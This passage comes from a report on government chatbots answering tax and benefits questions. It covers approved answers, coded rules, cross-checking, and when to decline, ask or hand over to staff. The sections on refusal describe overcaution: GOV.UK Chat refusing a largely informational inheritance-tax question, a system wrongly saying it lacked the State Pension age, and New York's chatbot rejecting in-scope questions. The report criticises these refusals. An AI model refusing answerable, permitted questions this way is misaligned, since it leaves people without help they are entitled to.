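The first figure is so low mainly because that version rejected 98 of the questions as outside its subject. Still, the biggest improvement came from simply giving extra weight to records whose titles match the question. This probably works well in Tlaxcala because each record describes one procedure and has a clear name. Long guidance pages with vague titles would benefit less.

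A system can also answer a question twice and reply only if the answers agree. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried this on 100 invented US tax cases. In another version, the model translated the rules and facts into a program, which separate software ran. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
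|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, two attempts that must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5, writing a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| o3, one attempt | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, two attempts that must agree | 41 | 17 | 42 |
| o3, writing a program | 75 | 15 | 10 |

For GPT-5, requiring two attempts to agree removed 15 wrong answers and lost only three correct ones. That is worthwhile if someone else can help the 18 people who get no answer. The nine remaining errors are harder to remove this way because both attempts reached the same wrong figure. A different model might catch more of them, since it would be less likely to have the same weaknesses, but the experiment did not test that. Asking a model to look for faults, which worked well on Sadowski and Chudziak's contradictory tax problems, also differs from asking it to solve the problem again.

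Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost, counting overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments and $270 for each case that needed other help. For GPT-5, the estimated cost averaged $299 per case with one attempt and $123 when it wrote a program, although the program gave fewer correct answers. About $92 of the $123 came from unanswered cases and only about $31 from wrong answers. The estimates are imprecise, particularly for the single attempt, where a few very large errors dominate the average.

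Ordinary code can check some facts more reliably than a second model. Tlaxcala's chatbot extracts each amount of money from an LLM's answer and looks for it in the official record. If an amount isn't in the record, the chatbot shows the prepared official text instead. In a test, the check caught all 40 false figures the researcher planted and raised no false alarms on 40 clean answers. It found no invented fees in the 40 answers the LLM wrote during eight weeks of public use, though with so few answers the true rate could be as high as 9%.

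The check doesn't verify that a figure belongs to the right item. If a licence costs 500 pesos to obtain and 200 to renew, an answer that swaps the two fees will pass. A fee copied correctly from the wrong record will also pass. Reviewers found two errors in one sample of 40 answers, and both came from the record of a neighbouring procedure.

### Answers that people approve in advance

An agency can avoid many of these problems by having software choose prewritten answers rather than write its own. Tlaxcala's chatbot covers 1,143 state procedures, each with a record that lists details such as the cost, requirements and office hours. It handled 340 of 380 interactions (89%) with prepared text, including refusals and menus of options. An LLM wrote the other 40 answers.

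Fixed wording protects exact terms that an LLM might alter. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a survey of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a system that drafts civil protection alerts. With a small model, the official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts when code built the message and locked the term, compared with 45% when the model translated freely. With a larger model, the figures were 98% and 71%. A translation can be accurate without being word for word, but a near-synonym may change the meaning of a warning or a legal condition.

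The software can still misinterpret a question and return the wrong answer. An approved answer can also be wrong or incomplete, as the swimmer's parents found with the IRS's tool, and everyone who receives it will get the same error.

Such errors are at least easy to correct. If HMRC had an approved reply about giving a house to a relative, a tax specialist could add the condition about main homes once and every user would see it. GOV.UK Chat's team says it cannot make fixes for particular questions, because every improvement has to work across the hundreds of thousands of pages the tool covers. That policy is fair for ordinary questions but hard to defend for a known error that could cost someone £23,000. An agency could keep approved answers for its most common and most costly questions and use RAG for the rest.

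### Rules written as code

Approved answers can't cover every combination of income, age and family size. When a rule depends on such facts, an agency can write it as a program. The LLM collects the facts from the user, the program does the calculation, and the LLM explains the result.

The US limit on deducting state and local taxes is a good candidate. For most taxpayers with incomes above $500,000, the limit for 2025 is:

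**Limit = $40,000 − 30% × (income − $500,000), but never less than $10,000**

Someone with an income of $550,000 therefore has a limit of $25,000. An LLM might leave out the reduction and give the limit as $40,000, but a correct program will apply the reduction every time.

A program also shows when facts are missing. The rule on winter fuel payments depends on a person's total taxable income, so a program could not give the pensioner a result from her £33,000 pension alone, and the chatbot would have to ask about any other income. But if the LLM wrongly recorded £33,000 as her total income, the program would return the wrong answer without warning. The tool should therefore ask users to confirm the facts it has recorded.

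The strongest evidence for coded rules comes from an experiment reported in *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers had LLMs translate US tax forms and their instructions into a program with a separate function for each box that needs a calculation. They ran it on sample returns, and the LLM rewrote the code when the results were wrong. They then tested the finished program on returns written by accountants, which the LLM had not seen during development. The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every assessed box correct.

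| Model | Alone | With web search | Coded rules, first draft | Coded rules, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 53% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 93% |

The last column uses the better of two repair methods. For the Claude models, most of the gain came from repair, and Opus's first draft of the code did worse than Opus with web search. So the reliability came at least as much from testing the code as from writing it.

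Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have run the models alone on 50 returns and the coded rules on 40, which would make the comparison slightly uneven. The ten extra returns can't explain the result, because even if GPT-6 with web search had failed on all of them, leaving them out would raise its score only to 83%.

Coded rules can still fail badly. On returns for 2024, GPT-5.5 got only the line that calculates the refund wrong, but that error made every return with a refund wrong, and only 35% of returns were correct after repair. The test returns also used only about 73% of the program's branches, the paths it takes for different circumstances, so a program could pass every test and still contain a wrong rule for an unusual family.

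Han and colleagues therefore compared 50 of Opus's functions with human-written versions, using an AI tool to look for a proof that the two always gave the same result. The tool found a proof for 43. Opus's version was wrong in six of the other seven cases. In the seventh, the human version was wrong because it used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

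An agency would need to maintain this code every year. The US government's Direct File program took more than two years and $16 million to build, and automatic drafting could make such projects much cheaper. But the experiment used complete, orderly facts, so it did not test whether an LLM could get them from a confused taxpayer in conversation, which may be harder. The code was also based on forms and instructions, so it would omit any exception that the IRS had left out of them.

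There is less evidence outside tax. *DeonticBench* (2026) pairs questions about state housing law and immigration decisions with programs that encode the rules, so researchers can now run similar tests in those areas. Some of those rules will be hard to code. For example, a program can warn a permanent resident that her eight months abroad may interrupt the residence she needs for citizenship, but it cannot calculate whether an immigration officer will accept her reasons for going.

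## When should a chatbot decline, ask back or pass the question to a person?

When a chatbot cannot settle a question, such as how an immigration officer will view a long absence, it can decline to answer, give a partial answer and state its limits, ask for a missing fact, or pass the question to a member of staff. The table shows how a chatbot might do each when a woman asks whether she will owe tax on a house she gives to her sister, the question GOV.UK Chat got wrong.

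| Response | What she might read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about tax on gifts." | She learns nothing and may ask a less reliable source |
| Partial answer | "Tax may be due, because a gift like this usually counts as a sale at market value. Some reliefs could change that." | She still doesn't know what she owes |
| Clarifying question | "Has the house been your main home for as long as you have owned it?" | It takes longer, and she may misunderstand the question |
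| Handover | "I'm connecting you to a tax adviser, who can see this conversation." | The adviser may be busy, or wrong |

Any of these would have been better for her than a false "no". The partial answer is probably the best start because it is short and would make her pause before signing anything.

An agency also decides in advance how to limit the topics, sources or kinds of question its chatbot will handle, which is called scoping. GOV.UK Chat uses only GOV.UK guidance and does not give advice. According to Which?, it also offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. Such limits prevent errors only if the software applies them sensibly. New York's chatbot applied its limits poorly and turned away questions about the city's own services.

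### How GOV.UK Chat chooses a response

GOV.UK Chat can decline a question at several points. According to DSIT's record, ordinary code first rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. An LLM then classifies what the user wants, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and picks a response from a fixed set. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages. A final check can also block a finished answer if it gives advice.

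The Government Digital Service (GDS) prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one. This is right for questions about legal duties, but in the web pilot some people got no answer only because of how they had phrased their question. The designers therefore let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. In March 2026, GDS reported an answer rate of 88% for questions within scope, but did not give the rate before the change.

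This improvement did not help the pensioner who asked about her winter fuel payment two months later. Her question was unambiguous but left out her other income, and the chatbot answered without asking about it.

### What a refusal costs

Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On the third attempt, it displayed a message that the response had not met its content guidelines and suggested rephrasing, so the final check had probably blocked a finished answer. The tester then asked how to reduce the value of an estate for inheritance tax purposes, but the chatbot still did not answer.

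Much of the answer is general information, even though the question sounds like a request for advice. According to GOV.UK, gifts to a spouse or a charity are usually exempt, and most other gifts are free of the tax if the giver lives for another seven years. The chatbot could have listed those rules without advising the user what to do. GDS intends its router to offer a constructive way forward even when the chatbot cannot give the advice someone wants, and inviting the user to rephrase does not achieve this if the chatbot then refuses again.

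GOV.UK Chat did answer Which?'s question about tax on rent. It correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for registering, but it left out that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord with £9,000 in rent and £4,000 in expenses who deducted both would declare £4,000 of profit instead of £5,000 and, at a 20% tax rate, underpay by £200.

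The chatbot refused a question that it could have answered in part, and gave an incomplete answer to another without mentioning the gap. This probably happened because the router separates requests for advice from other questions. That distinction is a poor guide to how likely an answer is to be wrong, or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

When a government chatbot doesn't answer a question, people may ask a less reliable chatbot. LITRG's *Where will people go for help* (2025) describes a test in which someone new to delivery work asked HMRC's digital assistant how to pay tax. It replied, "I do not understand what you want help with. Try using fewer words". ChatGPT answered the same question with a clear step-by-step guide, but the guide included a national insurance rate that had never existed and an earnings threshold from the previous tax year.

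Some refusals are unnecessary. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk describes a British government team's review of 200 real questions and answers from a retrieval system connected to GOV.UK. When one user asked for the State Pension age, the system replied that it did not have that information. Kowalczyk's suggested answer says that the age is 66 for most people and rising to 67, and offers help with planning for retirement.

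### Asking for the missing fact

Even research agents, AI tools that search for sources and write long answers, often fail to identify when a question lacks important details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested these agents on such questions, and every agent most often answered without identifying the gap. When agents did identify it, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking.

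Instructions make a large difference. In *LexPilot*, models that were free to predict a verdict straight away rarely told users that details were missing. A separate test required the models to ask a question and allowed two attempts. A question counted as useful if it was relevant to the point at issue and could be answered from the facts of the case. The best model, Claude Opus 5, still failed to ask a useful question in about 26% of consultations. A model trained for legal work was fairly good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking about them, so an agency should test the two skills separately.

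A question is useful only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that in software projects, "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives little guidance, while a very technical question may ask for something the user cannot know. In the tax examples, the pensioner could have answered "Do you have any other taxable income, such as wages or rent?", but the taxpayer with the MBA could not know the technical meaning of the IRS's "already established" question.

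Some facts, such as the user's location, are worth asking for every time. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) presents a legal chatbot that first has users select their location so that it applies the right law. It then asks multiple-choice questions based on what the user left out. A tenant in Glasgow would not need to know that Scottish housing law is different, because she would already have selected Scotland.

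Too many questions can put people off, especially if each round takes GOV.UK Chat another ten seconds. *Getting in the Door* (2024) tested older models on applications for legal aid. Their most common error was an unnecessary follow-up question, with 83 cases, compared with 49 wrong acceptances and three wrong rejections. That is a fairly safe pattern of errors for a screening tool, since a needless question takes a minute and a wrong rejection could leave someone without a lawyer. For a chatbot that explains the law, a sensible rule is to ask only when the possible replies would lead to different answers.

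### Handing over to staff

HMRC has for years had a way to pass users from its digital assistant to a human adviser, who is available by webchat on many subjects. According to HMRC, the adviser can read the whole conversation, so the user should not have to start again. Once the user passes an identity check, the adviser can also open their tax account and give answers that no general chatbot could.

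LITRG found this handover hard to use in July 2025. After an unhelpful reply, the assistant might offer only to end the chat or take another question. Users had to guess that they could type "I'd like to speak to an adviser". Sometimes no adviser was available, and when LITRG checked, the queue for income tax was 27 minutes. LITRG wants the assistant to mention webchat whenever it cannot answer, an improvement that would cost little. ACUS similarly recommends that US agencies provide a route to a human representative for anyone whose question goes unanswered or who has trouble with the tool.

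A chatbot also can't pass a question to a person when no staff are working. The support page for the UK government's sign-in service, *Contact GOV.UK One Login*, offers a digital assistant at any time, but staff only from 8am to 8pm on weekdays, which is 60 of the 168 hours in a week. Someone who discovers on a Saturday that a deadline falls on Sunday cannot reach a person in time.

GOV.UK Chat had no handover to an adviser during its pilots, although some users wanted to speak to someone with access to their personal information. Members of the public also sought this kind of help in the comments under GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), where they asked for a tax adviser and to cancel a visa application. Staff replied with links to the right contact pages. In that post, GDS said it was exploring handover to departments' support staff, among other ideas. It also envisaged passing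 some users to a department's own AI agent, which would not help anyone who needs a person's judgement.

The position does not appear to have changed since. When the chatbot launched in May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still planned only to "explore" better support for people who need to contact a department. In late November, GDS promised on the government's roadmap page, *GOV.UK app*, that a more conversational chatbot would guide users to more complete answers by March 2027. It did not mention advisers.

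Staffing may be part of the reason. DSIT told Civil Service World that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. If it took on 50,000 queries a day and answered 88% of them, the people who asked the other 6,000 would still need help.

### The trade-off between coverage and error

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right, so 200 people receive a wrong answer. It is then changed to decline 120 of the hardest questions and pass them to staff. It gets 90% of the other 880 right, which leaves 88 wrong answers. Whether the remaining 120 people get a correct answer depends on the staff. The table uses two of the accuracy rates that Canada's auditors found for tax agents answering general questions, 54% and 17%.

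| Arrangement | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers everything | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Chatbot declines 120, no handover | 792 | 88 | 120 |
| Staff answer the 120, 54% right | 857 | 143 | 0 |
| Staff answer the 120, 17% right | 812 | 188 | 0 |
| Staff are 54% right, but only half the callers get through | 824 | 116 | 60 |

If the staff are right 17% of the time, they add about 100 wrong answers, and the whole arrangement prevents only 12 of the original 200. If they are right 54% of the time, they add about 55. Handover therefore helps only to the extent that staff are accurate and reachable.

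The second row also shows how an agency could make its chatbot look better while correctly informing fewer people. Declining the hard questions raises the accuracy rate from 80% to 90%, but eight fewer people get a right answer. Agencies should publish the answer rate next to the accuracy rate.

The case depends on the chatbot declining the right questions. It would have got 112 of the 120 questions it declined wrong (200 minus 88), so almost any adviser would do better. If it declined 120 at random instead, its accuracy on the rest would stay at 80%, giving 176 wrong answers. Staff who are right 54% of the time would add 55, for a total of 231, compared with 200 if the chatbot had answered everything.

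Research on abstention (declining to answer) suggests that models do not decide well on their own when to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 leading models of the time on questions with missing facts, false premises or no known answer. Carefully written standing instructions made the models decline more often when they should, but did not fix their poor reasoning about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved, yet often fail to tell the user when it can't. Training may help models act on these signs. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention from rewarding economical reasoning, though its tests included school maths problems, which are much tidier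 than a benefit claim.

An agency can test how well its chatbot chooses which questions to decline. It could have the chatbot draft answers to the questions it declines, hide the drafts from users, and ask experts to grade a sample. If most of the drafts are right, the chatbot is declining too often.

### Giving the chatbot to staff instead

Some developers have built chatbots for caseworkers, who can check an answer before giving it to the public. Code for America (2026), a US non-profit, is working with Anthropic on tools that help caseworkers with difficult policy questions, among other tasks. Such tools could also help staff answer more accurately when a public chatbot passes them a question.

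*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw suggestions that the researchers had prepared, and the share that was correct varied from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% correct got 76% right.

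Having a person review a chatbot's answers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. On easy questions, 75% of unaided caseworkers chose the right answer, compared with about 30% of those who saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy.

The questions a chatbot passes to a person are the ones it is most likely to get wrong. If the adviser's screen shows the chatbot's suggested answer, the adviser may repeat the error that the handover should have prevented. It would be safer to show the adviser the conversation and the relevant official pages, without a suggested answer.

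Staff may not use the tool much either. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time.

Another experiment tested whether AI could help Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims, and who often have to ask the worker or employer for more facts, to ask better questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*) built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. The officials rated it highly, and results were better than in historical cases. But in a randomised trial, officials who used the tool worked no better or faster than those who didn't, though it may have made their work more consistent. An agency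 that relied on satisfaction scores or the historical comparison would have judged the tool a success.

The researchers also noticed that many of the officials kept their own collections of questions, which they copied and adapted for each claim. Those collections would be a good starting point for a public chatbot's clarifying questions, because they show which facts decide real cases.

### Which questions to pass on

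Whether a handover is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how much better the staff are:

**Benefit of handover = (chatbot's error rate − staff's error rate) × share who act on a wrong answer × average loss**

Suppose a chatbot gets 8% of benefit eligibility questions wrong, staff get 3% wrong, 30% of people act on a wrong answer, and they lose $2,000 on average. Each handover prevents $30 of expected harm, which justifies a conversation that costs the agency $15. For a routine filing deadline, with a 4% error rate, 40% acting on a wrong answer and an average loss of $100, even staff who made no errors would prevent only $1.60 of harm per handover. If staff are less accurate than the chatbot, handover does harm, and the harm grows with the stakes, so the agency should train its staff before handing questions over to them.

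The chatbot cannot do this sum for every user, so it needs simpler triggers. The following are proposals, and the support for them varies.

| Trigger | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has failed to answer | The new delivery driver | ACUS recommends contact with a person |
| The law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts | Deducting the cost of an MBA | ACUS recommends openness about the limits of the answer, but not specifically handover |
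| The user could lose income or legal status | The permanent resident's eight months abroad | Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use chatbots for questions such as benefit eligibility |
| The user could face a penalty | Leaving income off a tax return | Which? thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to get a fine overturned |
| A right is about to expire | The widow's three months to claim | Courts often cannot restore a right that has lapsed under a statute |

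Only the first is a direct recommendation that chatbots pass people to staff. Gosciak and colleagues' suggestion concerns trained caseworkers, but it applies more strongly to the public, who know less about the rules. The last two follow from how hard it is to undo the loss afterwards.

These triggers would overwhelm staff if the chatbot applied them to every question that mentions a deadline or a penalty. "When is my tax return due?" has a fixed answer for most people, so an approved reply and one question about where the user lives would usually be enough. The chatbot should pass on a deadline question when the date depends on disputed facts, or when the user may already have missed it.

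People do not always mention the fact that a trigger depends on. In *Getting in the Door*, one model missed the possibility that "I need help fighting this in court" meant a court had already set a trial date. The chatbot could ask whether the user has received a letter with a date on it. If the answer is yes and the office is closed, the chatbot should tell the user to act by that date, link to the official form and offer a call when staff return.
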